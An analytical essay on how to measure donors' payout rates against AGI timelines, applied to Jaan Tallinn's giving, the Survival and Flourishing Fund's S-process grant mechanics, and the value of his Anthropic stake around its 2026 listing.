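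The best-known American ranking of donors uses transfers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How the Chronicle Compiled Its List of the Top 50 Donors* (2025) explains that the list counts gifts to donors' own foundations and donor-advised funds but not the grants those vehicles later make. Alice Walton, a Walmart heir, gave $350 million through her foundation to an Arkansas health system in 2024, but the grant did not qualify her for the list. MacKenzie Scott, who received a large holding of Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, gave $2 billion to charities that year but was not listed because she wouldn't disclose how much she had put into her giving vehicles.

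The Chronicle's method measures how much wealth donors have given up for good. It is a poor guide to whether the money will have any effect before AGI, because money given to a foundation may stay there for a long time (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026, *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year*).

Forbes does roughly the opposite when it scores the giving of the 400 richest Americans. According to its method, as reprinted by Graphic Online, it counts only money that has been paid out, not pledges or money still held in a foundation. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How We Value Charitable Contributions Matters* objects that this leaves out gifts to donor-advised funds and anonymous gifts from them, and so undervalues long-term and private giving.

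That is a fair complaint about a ranking of generosity, but a comparison with AGI timelines should leave out money that is still waiting to be granted. The point about anonymity still applies. Outsiders can't see every grant, so a donor's known grants are a minimum estimate of their giving.

Pledges distort annual giving figures because the Chronicle counts a multi-year pledge as one sum in the year the donor makes it. In June 2024 Warren Buffett gave the Gates Foundation more than $4 billion in shares, but the Chronicle left the gift off its list because it was an instalment on a 2006 pledge. The same rule would record the invented donor as giving $250 million in one year and nothing in the next four, although her charities receive $50 million in each of the five years.

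Grants paid are therefore the best numerator for most purposes, and they correspond to what Tallinn calls endpoint grants. American foundations list them in their tax filings, but the official payout figure in those filings also includes things like staff salaries, office costs and charitable loans. The 979 foundations Renz studied together averaged $19.9 billion a year in payout but only $16.7 billion in giving, or 6.8% and 5.7% of their assets.

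Whether to count all of a donor's giving or only her AI safety grants depends on what she thinks AGI will do. If she thinks it will make money worthless, she has a reason to hurry with malaria grants too, so all her giving counts. If she only wants to influence how AGI turns out, only her AI grants have a deadline. If she has $1 billion and gives $10 million a year to AI safety, dividing her whole fortune by those grants gives a horizon of 100 years, which is misleading because she may not have meant to spend it all on AI. If she has set aside a fifth of it, or $200 million, for AI, the horizon is 20 years.

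### Counting the same money twice

Suppose the invented donor moves $50 million into her foundation, which gives it to a donor-advised fund, which grants it to a team of researchers. The researchers have received $50 million, so her implied horizon is still 20 years. But each transfer is recorded as a gift, and adding up all three gives $150 million, a payout rate of 15% and an implied horizon of under seven years. That total would wrongly suggest that she is on course to finish by her median date.

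This happens in real accounts. When a donor moves money from a fund at one provider to a fund at another, the first provider books the transfer as a grant to charity and the second books it as a new contribution. Andreoni and Madoff (2020), in *Calculating DAF Payout and What We Learn When We Do It Correctly*, found that such transfers from Fidelity Charitable, a large American provider, to 24 others raised Fidelity's payout rate from 14.75% to 15.17% in 2017. The effect is small, but they checked only a few dozen of the more than 1,100 providers. It can be far larger for a single donor with several vehicles, as in the invented case.

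Adding a foundation's grants to its donor's total from the Chronicle's list counts the same money twice. The safest way to avoid this is to count money at only one point on its way from donor to recipient. The Chronicle counts it when it enters a foundation and Forbes counts it when it leaves, so each method is consistent by itself.

### What counts as the fortune

The denominator can move the answer as much as the numerator does. Let the invented donor's $1 billion consist of $250 million in her foundation and $750 million of her own, of which $600 million is in shares under a lock-up. She has promised to give away half of the total. The $50 million of grants paid now gives five different results:

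| Wealth counted | Amount | Payout rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the foundation | $1 billion | 5% | 20 years |
| Personal fortune only | $750 million | 6.7% | 15 years |
| The half she has pledged | $500 million | 10% | 10 years |
| Money that can be sold now, including the foundation's | $400 million | 12.5% | 8 years |
| The foundation's assets | $250 million | 20% | 5 years |

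Measuring donations against the foundation's assets makes the donor's giving look fastest, and the figure is the easiest to check because foundations publish their accounts. But it only measures how long the foundation would last if the donor never added more money. A donor could keep a small foundation, refill it every January and have an implied horizon of one year while her own fortune hardly shrank.

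Pledged wealth is the right figure to use when asking whether a donor will keep a promise in time, but it makes donors who pledge less appear to give faster. If a donor with $1 billion pledged only a tenth of it, giving $50 million a year would use up the pledge in two years.

Counting only the assets a donor can sell now is a fairer test of what she could have given this year, since she shouldn't be blamed for keeping shares she wasn't allowed to sell. But a lock-up usually ends within months, and the amount she can sell then jumps. It is clearest to give the rate on all her wealth as the main figure, with the rate on saleable assets next to it. In the invented case these are 5% and 12.5%, so the lock-up explains a good part, but not quite all, of the gap between her pace and the one a seven-year timeline implies.

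The gifts counted must come from the wealth they are divided by. If the denominator is the foundation's assets, gifts the donor makes from her own bank account don't belong in the numerator. If the denominator is her personal fortune, the natural numerator is everything she gives from it, including transfers to the foundation.

Forbes has introduced another measure, True Net Worth, which shouldn't be used to calculate a payout rate because it counts wealth donors don't have. Forbes says it calculates the figure as if donors had kept every share they gave away and invested the cash they gave. Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away* (2026) reports that this raises Bill Gates's fortune from $108 billion to $464 billion. The measure is a reasonable way to credit people who gave early, but it understates how fast they are giving now. If Gates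 gave $10 billion in a year, that would be about 9% of his actual fortune but only 2% of his True Net Worth.

Finally, the payout rate depends on when we measure the wealth. American donor-advised funds granted about $19.4 billion in 2017, and Andreoni and Madoff calculated the payout rate in three ways. The grants were 22.4% of the assets at the start of the year, 17.2% of the assets at the end, and 14.7% of the end-of-year assets plus the grants. Andreoni and Madoff prefer the last measure because it covers all the money that was available to give during the year and can never exceed 100%. Philanthropy Roundtable replies in *Behind the Debate* that this measure also counts gifts that reached the funds on 31 December, too late to be granted that year.

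The dispute matters little for most fortunes, but it does matter for one that is rising fast. If the invented donor's wealth doubles during the year, her $50 million is 5% of what she had in January and 2.5% of what was available by December. For publicly traded shares, large private foundations use a figure in between, the average of monthly values over the year.

### Whether the level fits and whether it responds

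We can check whether a donor's payout rate fits her current AGI timeline. We can also check whether her giving changed when her timeline did.

A donor may give quickly for reasons unrelated to AGI, as Chuck Feeney did. If another donor reads about GPT-4 and raises her annual giving from 1% to 4% of her fortune, she may well be responding to a new belief, but 4% still implies a horizon of 25 years. A change in the rate is better evidence that the belief is driving the giving, while we can use the rate itself to estimate how much money is likely to be left over.

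A donor whose fortune doesn't grow must give away 6.7% of the starting sum each year to finish in 15 years, or 14.3% to finish in seven. So if her median AGI forecast drops from 15 years away to seven, her payout rate should about double, however rich she is. This applies only if she aims to finish by her median date, but a donor who plans to keep a reserve should still raise her rate.

Asset prices can hide the response or imitate it. Say that the invented donor's median falls from 15 years to seven while her shares soar and her fortune grows from $1 billion to $4 billion. She raises her giving from $50 million a year to $150 million. It looks as if she has acted on her new timeline, because her giving has tripled. But her payout rate has fallen from 5% to 3.75%, and her implied horizon has grown from 20 years to almost 27. We can split the change into its parts:

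change in giving = change in wealth × change in payout rate

Her giving tripled because her wealth quadrupled while the share she gives fell by a quarter, from 5% to 3.75%. If she had ignored AGI and kept giving 5%, she would now be giving $200 million. The increase is therefore no evidence that the new timeline has affected her giving. It doesn't prove that the timeline has had no effect either, since she may not yet be able to sell the new wealth.

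Forbes's scores show the same effect among the 400 richest Americans. In its 2025 list, 74% of them had given away less than 5% of their fortunes over their lifetimes, the largest share since the scores began in 2020. Their net worths had also risen sharply, which can lower a score even if a donor gives as much as before.

Falling asset prices raise the payout rate even if giving stays the same. Between 2007 and 2009 the investments of the foundations that Renz studied lost 22% of their value, while their yearly payout hardly moved, from $19.8 billion to $19.7 billion. The median payout rate rose from 5.4% to 6.4%, but this doesn't show that the foundations had become more eager to spend. Heist and Vance-McMullen (2019), in *Understanding Donor Advised Funds*, similarly found that at nearly a thousand organisations that run such funds, contributions fell in recessions but grants stayed relatively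 stable.

Part of the reason is delay. Renz notes that many foundations base their giving on the previous year's assets or an average of several years, so payout lags wealth by at least a year. It makes sense to allow for the same delay when judging a donor, by comparing this year's grants with last year's fortune or by looking at several years together. But when assets are growing fast, an average of past years understates the money available, according to Candid's *What the donor advised fund payout rate means for philanthropy*. The donor with $4 billion would have a payout rate of 6% on her two-year average and 3.75% on her current fortune.

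A donor also has to give away a rising share of her remaining fortune each year as her expected AGI date approaches, even if that date never changes. If the date is seven years away and her investments don't grow, she needs to give a seventh (14%) of her money this year, a sixth (17%) of what remains next year and a fifth (20%) the year after. If she instead gives 14% of what remains every year, she will reach the date with about a third of her money unspent.

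## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides how much to grant and when

How quickly Tallinn's money reaches AI safety organisations depends partly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, finds people to evaluate them and recommends grants, but the donors decide whether to pay. This makes it more like an advisory service than a foundation with an endowment.

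The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded the charity, set up the fund with Tallinn's support. The fund has a donor-advised fund in its name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the fund's software, runs its operations and handles some of its payments, including grants to companies.

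Tallinn is the main funder, but others have joined him. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, a 2021 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as a partner in that year's second round. Dustin Moskovitz joined in 2026.

### From application to grant

The fund calls its method the S-process, with S for simulation. Critch and Tallinn developed it with the programmer Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A round goes roughly like this:

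1. An organisation fills in a form, which it can do at any time of year. To be sure of a place in the next round, it must receive a speculation grant, an advance that one of the fund's trusted volunteers approves. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.
2. Evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, read the applications. For each applicant, every evaluator enters a curve showing how valuable each further dollar would be. The curve normally falls, because a group spends its first money on its best project.
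3. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
4. The funder enters similar curves for the evaluators, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
5. The software combines all the curves and simulates an allocation.
6. The funder makes final adjustments, the fund publishes the recommendations, and payments begin.

Suppose a funder relies on two evaluators, Ann and Ben, to divide her money among a research lab, a training programme and a policy group. They each give a score from 0 to 10 to every $100,000 slice that an applicant might receive.

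| Slice the applicant receives | Ann: lab | Ann: training | Ann: policy | Ben: lab | Ben: training | Ben: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 2nd | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3rd | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4th | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5th | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The funder also rates the evaluators. She values the first slice Ann directs at 10, the second at 9, and so on, dropping by one each time. Ben starts at 8.5 and drops by two each time, because she trusts him less with large sums. In this simplified version, the software hands out one slice at a time. The evaluator whose next slice the funder values most directs it to the applicant they think would do the most good with it.

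| Order | Who directs the slice | Funder's rating | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 10 | Lab |
| 2 | Ann | 9 | Lab |
| 3 | Ben | 8.5 | Policy group |
| 4 | Ann | 8 | Lab |
| 5 | Ann | 7 | Training programme |
| 6 | Ben | 6.5 | Policy group |
| 7 | Ann | 6 | Lab |
| 8 | Ann | 5 | Training programme |
| 9 | Ben | 4.5 | Policy group |

If the funder spends $600,000, the lab gets $300,000, the policy group $200,000 and the training programme $100,000. The policy group receives a third of the money although Ann thinks it is useless. The fund wants results like this. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system generally favours grants that excite at least one evaluator, rather than grants that excite all of them.

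The 2025 round had three panels, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. They disagreed widely about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the Singularity Institute that Tallinn and Karnofsky had argued about in 2011. The Freedom evaluators recommended about $1.56 million for it, the Main evaluators $46,000, and the Fairness evaluators nothing.

### The funder controls the total

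The funder has to decide how much she values keeping a slice, because Ann's and Ben's ratings don't determine how much she should spend in total. If she rates keeping a slice at 6.2, she should fund the first six slices, which she rates higher, and keep the rest, for a total of $600,000 in grants. If she rates it at 4.2, she should fund all nine, for a total of $900,000.

A belief about AGI would enter the calculation here. If the funder comes to think AGI is near and will make money worthless, the slices she keeps are worth less to her, and she should fund more of the list. Tallinn apparently has a setting of this kind. In explaining a different calculation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* mentions leaving out his "discount factor" and his option to "hold funding". It doesn't define either term, but they presumably let him put a value on keeping money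 for later.

Tallinn's announced budgets don't bind him. In 2025, the Freedom and Fairness evaluators each had an expected budget of $2–4 million, but the Freedom evaluators directed $14 million and the Fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million. Funders can also turn down recommendations or make grants that the S-process didn't endorse.

The evaluators mainly decide how to divide the money, though they can also increase the total by convincing a funder to spend more. Tallinn is therefore mostly responsible if the fund's rounds are too small for his timeline.

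For the same reason, a single grant is weak evidence of what the funder believes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 includes $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. A year earlier, he had made a point of saying that he wasn't among those calling for a pause. He may have changed his mind, or he may have trusted an evaluator who liked the group.

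### Paying before the round ends

A round takes six to eight months, which is a long time for a donor who thinks AGI may be only a few years away. Recipients normally get their money after the fund announces the results. The fund ran two regular rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, but has run only one a year since 2024. The deadline for the 2026 main round was 22 April, so an organisation that ran short of money in May would have had to wait for the next year's round.

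Speculation grants are meant to shorten the wait. Speculators, who approve them, can decide within a week of a request, and most organisations then receive the money within a month, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The programme dates from January 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute. By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of around $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. Each budget is an entry in the fund's spreadsheet, and Speculators never receive the money.

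Speculation grants mostly give recipients money months earlier than they would otherwise have got it. If a group receives $50,000 in May and the evaluators recommend $200,000 for it in September, it gets another $150,000. If they recommend only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. In 2025, $6.15 million of the recommended money had already gone out as speculation grants, and only $0.59 million was paid beyond what the evaluators recommended.

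Tallinn also decides how fast this programme grows. When a round ends, the evaluators judge the speculation grants, and a Speculator whose grants were good gets a larger budget. The fund gives the example of a Speculator who starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it. The software calculates that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has chosen to refill budgets at three times that figure, so the Speculator gets back $99,000 and now has $249,000. With a multiple of one, she would have got back $33,000 and had $183,000.

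Some money bypasses the rounds. Since 2024 a small Initiative Committee, which includes Tallinn, has made grants without waiting for applications. Survival and Flourishing Corp is offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI companies check one another's security, and Tallinn has promised at least $5 million of it. The prize money will be spent slowly if nobody wins it soon, but a prize can offer a large sum for work that no existing organisation is doing.

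### Matching pledges and the "contested" money

In 2025 the fund began to offer part of its money only if recipients raise some elsewhere. An applicant chooses how much it wants as an ordinary grant, how much it hopes to raise from other donors, and a matching rate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of a group that asks for an ordinary grant of $35,000 and hopes to raise $50,000, with the funder adding $2 for every dollar raised, up to $100,000. If the evaluators recommend $250,000 in total, the group receives $150,000 unconditionally and must raise the full $50,000 to get the other $100,000. If it raises only $20,000, it gets $40,000 of the matching money.

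Applicants don't have to accept this condition, but the software favours those who do. It estimates how much outside money a pledge will bring in and scales up the evaluators' curves accordingly. A group willing to raise $100,000 from others to claim $100,000 from Tallinn therefore looks like a better use of his money than an equally good group that wants the whole amount as an ordinary grant.

Matching can delay payments, though. Recipients claim their money each quarter after showing proof of donations, and they can choose a deadline as late as 30 September of the following year. Tallinn keeps whatever they don't claim. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in 2025 depended on matching donations, so the announced total overstates what recipients were certain to get.

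Tallinn explained the pledges in early 2025 as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, "as SFF funds are getting ridiculously contested". He presumably meant that many good applicants were competing for a limited sum. If so, a lack of worthwhile applicants didn't keep the 2025 budget down, because a funder with many good applicants could have made more grants.

The evaluators' lists support this reading. After the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommended grants beyond the level Tallinn had funded, in the hope that other donors would make them. Benjamin Todd, an evaluator in 2024, had made a similar appeal in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, writing that the Center for AI Safety and its political arm had received $1.1 million and $1.6 million from that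 year's round but could use more. The appeals show that people Tallinn had chosen to advise him saw useful grants left unfunded. He may still have been right not to fund them, because these groups might well have used further money less effectively than the first million.

Tallinn may have had good reasons to hold back. Most of his wealth was in private companies when he wrote, and he may not have been able to sell much of it. The fund also wants recipients to have several donors, so that they don't depend on one man's fortune or opinions. Here Tallinn accepted some delay in order to spread the cost among donors.

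### What the rounds add up to

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its pages on the latest rounds show how much it expected to distribute in each round and how much it finally announced.

| Round | Announced estimate ($ million) | Final total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| First half of 2020 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| Second half of 2020 | 2.5–3 | 3.63 |
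| First half of 2021 | 9–10 | 9.76 |
| Second half of 2021 | 8–12 | 9.61 |
| First half of 2022 | 5–10 | 8.06 |
| Second half of 2022 | 8 | 10 |
| First half of 2023 | 10 | 21 |
| Second half of 2023 | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 main round | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2024 round on AI hardware safeguards | 1–4 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 |
| 2026 main round | 14–28 | 63.64 |
| 2026 theme rounds | 6–12 | Due by the end of November 2026 |

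The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme that aimed to answer applicants within 60 days. Tallinn was also its largest funder. For 2026, the fund originally expected to distribute a total of $20–40 million across the main round and the three theme rounds.

In ten of the thirteen completed rounds, the total granted was above the top of the estimated range, three times only slightly, and it was never below the bottom. The evaluators may keep finding more good applicants than Tallinn expects, or he may announce cautious figures to avoid disappointing anyone. Either way, the estimates are more like minimums than plans, so a total above the estimate isn't evidence that he has become more worried about how soon AGI will arrive.

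Yearly grant totals fell from about $42 million in 2023 to $24 million in 2024, then rose to $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026 before the theme rounds. The latest increase looks like what one would expect from a donor whose timeline had shortened.

Nearly all the growth since 2025 came from Moskovitz. The grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, which together come within about half a million dollars of the announced total. Tallinn's part was almost the same as in 2025, and about $9 million of it was again in matching pledges. His part alone still exceeded the top of the estimate.

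Tallinn's $34 million is probably only part of his giving for 2026. In 2024 the two rounds came to about $24 million, while he counted $51 million of endpoint grants for that year. This round is also a poor guide to what he will do once he can sell his Anthropic shares, because the fund had planned to announce the main results in September, before the company's listing.

### Climate, animals and human enhancement

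The three theme rounds of 2026 cover climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. The fund expects each to distribute $2–4 million of Tallinn's money. Each has its own evaluators with relevant expertise, who consider only applications to their theme. By mid-November the fund had not announced any results.

In announcing its climate round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited work on carbon capture, alternative energy and ecosystem restoration, much of which produces benefits over decades. A donor with a short timeline, such as a median of 2033, may still value this work in case AGI comes late or never, though a donor who was certain that AGI would arrive in 2031 and make everything else irrelevant would have little reason to fund it.

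The animal welfare round can fit a short AGI timeline quite well. Its organisers argue that how people treat animals now may influence the laws, norms and training objectives that shape AI systems. If so, the work has to happen before those systems become very powerful. But the round is also open to projects with no connection to AI, such as better farming technology.

Funding for human self-enhancement is harder to match to an AGI timeline. The organisers think that more intelligent people could keep pace with AI, which makes the research sound urgent, but they also ask what the next century of enhancements might look like. Such slow research would help only if AGI came late or somebody delayed it, as the open letters from Tallinn's institute have urged.

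The fund says it chose these themes to support a wider range of causes and organisations, including some that would not have done well in earlier rounds. That is a decision about where the money should go rather than how fast. The themes would be evidence of weak urgency if they had taken money away from AI safety, but Tallinn's grants in the main round exceeded the estimate by at least $6 million, the low end of what the fund expected all three theme rounds to cost together.

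## Jaan Tallinn's giving from 2020 to 2026

Tallinn promised to make endpoint grants worth at least 20,000 ether each year from 2020 to 2024, valued at ether's lowest price that year. He published the promise "for common knowledge", and every April or May from 2021 to 2025 he reported how much he had given.

Using the year's lowest price made the promise easier to keep. Suppose ether starts a year at $1,500, falls to $1,000 in June and ends the year at $4,000. Tallinn would owe $20 million in grants, although 20,000 ether would fetch $80 million in December. If he held 20,000 ether, he could raise enough by selling it on any day of the year. He also knew on 1 January the most he could owe, since the year's lowest price couldn't be higher than that day's price.

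Tallinn promised the same minimum amount of ether each year, so his giving in dollars would rise only if ether's price rose or he chose to exceed the minimum. A donor who expected little time before AGI might have promised more in the early years, or a rising share of their remaining money.

Tallinn exceeded his minimum commitment in all five years. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* and *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*. For 2020, he said only that he gave about twice the minimum, so that year's commitment and ether price are inferred from his grants. The last column converts each year's grants into ether at that year's lowest price.

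| Year | Lowest ether price | Commitment ($ million) | Endpoint grants ($ million) | Grants ÷ commitment | Grants in ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $110 | About 2 | 4.3 | About 2 | About 40,000 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | 14.4 | 22 | 1.5 | 31,000 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | 19.9 | 23 | 1.2 | 23,000 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | 23.8 | 44 | 1.8 | 37,000 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | 42 | 51 | 1.2 | 24,000 |

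The grants add up to about $144 million, compared with a total commitment of about $102 million. After Anthropic's listing, Ámbito put Tallinn's lifetime giving at more than $140 million, and CzechCrunch put it at about $150 million. Both figures probably reflect the $144 million in grants, in which case they leave out what he gave before 2020 and after 2024.

Tallinn compiled the numbers himself. In 2023 he told a reader that he had just spent several days writing code to combine and clean up the data. His method varies slightly from year to year. The 2021 total includes $1.9 million for organisations that pass money on to others, and he noted that some of it probably shouldn't count. The 2023 total includes about $0.8 million of software and administrative costs, while the 2024 total leaves out $2 million of them. He also seems to assign a grant to the year he awarded it, even if the money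 goes out a few months later. None of these choices changes whether he kept his promise.

### What drove the rise

Tallinn's yearly grants grew about twelvefold between 2020 and 2024. This is what one might expect from a donor who had watched the arrival of ChatGPT and decided that he had little time left. But ether's yearly low grew about twentyfold over the same period, and his commitment grew with it. The change in his grants splits into two parts:

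change in grants (× 12) ≈ change in the ether price (× 20) × change in grants measured in ether (× 0.6)

Measured in ether, Tallinn gave about 40% less in 2024 than in 2020. If he had kept giving twice the minimum, he would have granted about $84 million in 2024 instead of $51 million. The rise in his giving in dollars therefore can't show that he was responding to a shorter timeline, because a donor who only kept a promise made in 2020 would have increased his giving even faster.

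The events of 2022 also suggest that the price of ether mattered a good deal to how much Tallinn gave. That April, he mentioned a large charitable project that he had not yet counted, and said he would probably report it later if the price held, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process couldn't handle so much money by itself. He apparently expected to owe far more than he had in 2021. Ether then fell to $993.64, which cut his obligation to just under $20 million, and he gave $23 million. That total doesn't suggest he was racing to spend, though his wealth had presumably fallen along with ether, so he may have had less to give.

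In 2023, by contrast, Tallinn's grants nearly doubled although ether's low rose by only a fifth, and he gave about $20 million more than he had promised. A new sense of urgency is a reasonable explanation, since OpenAI released GPT-4 that March and his institute published its letter calling for a pause. Another is the uncounted charitable project, which he had said he might report retroactively. He also helped to fund Lightspeed Grants that year.

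If Tallinn's timeline shortened in 2023, it seems unlikely to have lengthened again in 2024. Yet in 2024 he exceeded his commitment by only $9 million, less than half the previous year's excess, even though his grants rose by about $7 million. From 2022 to 2024 his grants grew by a factor of 2.2 and the ether price by a factor of 2.1. He could therefore have increased his grants in 2023 ahead of a rise in ether that would have required the increase anyway. Or he may have decided to give more in dollars, and the ether price later rose enough to require that amount. The yearly totals fit both explanations.

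The share of his fortune that Tallinn gave away each year must have risen several times over between 2020 and 2024. The $4.3 million he gave in 2020 was about half a percent of the $900 million he was thought to be worth in 2019. For the $51 million he gave in 2024 to be an equally small share, he would have needed a fortune of more than $10 billion, and nobody put it anywhere near that.

The most likely reason Tallinn's giving sped up is that ether rose much faster than his other assets. He had promised to give a fixed amount of ether, so the promise took a larger share of his total wealth as ether outpaced the rest. The fund he mostly gave through was also new in 2019 and needed a few years to find enough applicants. He could therefore have given at this faster pace without changing his mind about AGI after 2020.

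The size of the promise may still have reflected his concern, voiced in 2018, about how much time he had left to spend his money. But he tied the promise to the price of ether rather than to a date for AGI, and its terms did not require him to give faster if his forecast changed.

### "No plan"

In the comments on Tallinn's 2024 overview, which he published in April 2025, a reader asked whether he had an end-game plan for his giving in light of his timelines. Tallinn answered, "no plan, my timelines are quite uncertain". He added that even if he knew for sure that money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on".

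This is his clearest known statement on whether his AGI timeline sets the pace of his giving. It doesn't, at least not through any schedule. He still took seriously the idea that money might stop mattering. In 2018 he had given that as a reason to spend his fortune while he could, but seven years later he had not made a plan based on it.

His first reason, uncertainty, is weak by itself. A donor who can't name a date can still divide the money among several giving schedules, as Dickens suggests. A very uncertain donor would put much of the money on slow schedules but would have to give some of it quickly. Tallinn may have been doing something like this informally, though he didn't describe it as a plan.

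The second reason is more serious because it would apply even to a donor who knew the date. But it seems to conflict with his remark in early 2025 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money was getting "ridiculously contested", which suggests good applicants were going unfunded.

The sums involved help reconcile the two remarks. In spring 2025 Tallinn had pledged at least $10 million to that year's round, and the evaluators later found worthwhile uses for about $35 million. His Anthropic shares alone were probably worth about $1 billion by then. Spending that much in two years would have meant giving $500 million a year, ten times his 2024 total. A $10 million round can easily leave good applicants unfunded even if there are too few of them to use $500 million. His answer explains why he didn't try to spend everything at once, but not why he stopped at $51 million instead of $80 million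 or $100 million.

When someone asked in the same comments why a European gave so much of his money in the United States, Tallinn said that was where the options were. He also mentioned habit, because when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived around San Francisco, apart from a few people in Oxford. A donor who finds projects through people he already knows may run out of projects to fund even when there are others he hasn't heard of.

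A third commenter thanked Tallinn for helping to launch AI 2027, the scenario in which very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Tallinn had paid for the work, but that doesn't make the scenario his own forecast. He called his timelines uncertain under the same post.

### Since the pledge ended

Tallinn's pledge ended in 2024, and he isn't known to have made another. He set no new minimum for his giving and no date by which he would finish. By February 2026 he had published neither a new pledge nor an overview for 2025. His earlier overviews had all come out in April or May, so the absence of one in February meant little, but none is known to have appeared since.

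His giving in 2025 is therefore only partly known. He made more than $4 million of endpoint grants in the first three months, not counting late payments from 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then announced about $35 million for the round he funded, of which almost $10 million depended on recipients finding other donors. The total is between $25 million and $39 million, depending on how much matching money recipients claimed and whether the fund's figure includes any of the early grants.

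The true figure is probably higher. In 2024 the fund's rounds made up less than half of his endpoint grants, and if the proportion was the same in 2025, he gave more than $70 million that year. But this is a guess based on a single year, and he may have moved more of his giving into the fund in 2025.

For 2026, the known amounts are about $34 million in the main round and an expected $6–12 million in the three theme rounds. He may again have given as much outside the fund as through it. Even so, his known giving has stayed at tens of millions of dollars a year while his fortune has grown to many billions.

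### What Anthropic's listing did to his fortune

Forbes estimates that Tallinn paid about $60 million for his Anthropic shares in the 2021 and 2022 funding rounds and now holds 1.15% of the company. He led the 2021 round, which raised $124 million in total. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic* mistakenly attributes that whole sum to him. Tallinn has never disclosed his stake, and he declined to comment when CNBC asked about it before the listing. Mint notes that the stake's value depends on how much later rounds diluted it and whether he has sold any shares.

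Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its proposed range of $70–78, and trading began the next day. At the offer price, Forbes valued Tallinn's stake at $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had paid. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to Sloan in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from the public offering and a private share sale alongside it, more than any company before it.

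The price soon fell. On 24 November the shares opened at $82.91 and reached $80.01, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*. The report also lists the share price in each earlier funding round, adjusted for a stock split.

At $83 a share, Tallinn's $15.6 billion stake is about 188 million shares. The table shows the value of that many shares at each date's price, as an estimate of what his holding was worth before the listing.

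| Date | Price per share | Value of 188 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.12 | $0.2 billion |
| Early 2024 | $3.00 | $0.56 billion |
| Early 2025 | $5.61 | $1.05 billion |
| Late summer 2025 | $14.10 | $2.7 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25.91 | $4.9 billion |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $11.1 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | $15.6 billion |
| First trade, 19 November 2026 | $111.50 | $21.0 billion |
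| First day's close | $97.17 | $18.3 billion |
| Low on 24 November 2026 | $80.01 | $15.0 billion |

The calculation assumes that he has neither bought nor sold shares since 2022. That is plausible, because $60 million would have bought at most about 230 million shares at the 2021 price, and fewer if he paid more in the second round. So he can't have sold much of the stake if Forbes is right about its size. But Forbes may have assumed that he sold nothing, in which case its estimate isn't evidence that he kept his shares.

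As the table shows, the stake gained more than four fifths of its offer-price value after late summer 2025, so Tallinn has had little time to adjust his giving to it. The value also fell by about $6 billion between the first trade and the low five days later. That drop is roughly forty times everything he gave in the five years of his pledge.

His total wealth moves with Anthropic's share price. Ámbito put it at $22.4 billion at the first trade, of which $21 billion was his Anthropic stake, leaving about $1.4 billion for everything else. Valuing the stake at the offer price and adding the same $1.4 billion gives about $17 billion. Forbes estimated just over $20 billion on a day when the shares were higher. The $17 billion figure is a safer basis for judging his giving, since the shares were trading around the offer price again by 24 November.

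### When he can sell

Tallinn can't yet turn most of this wealth into grants because Anthropic's prospectus contains a lock-up, which limits when shareholders can sell. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, some shares could be sold on the first day of trading, and others become sellable in many stages, depending on fixed dates and the company's results.

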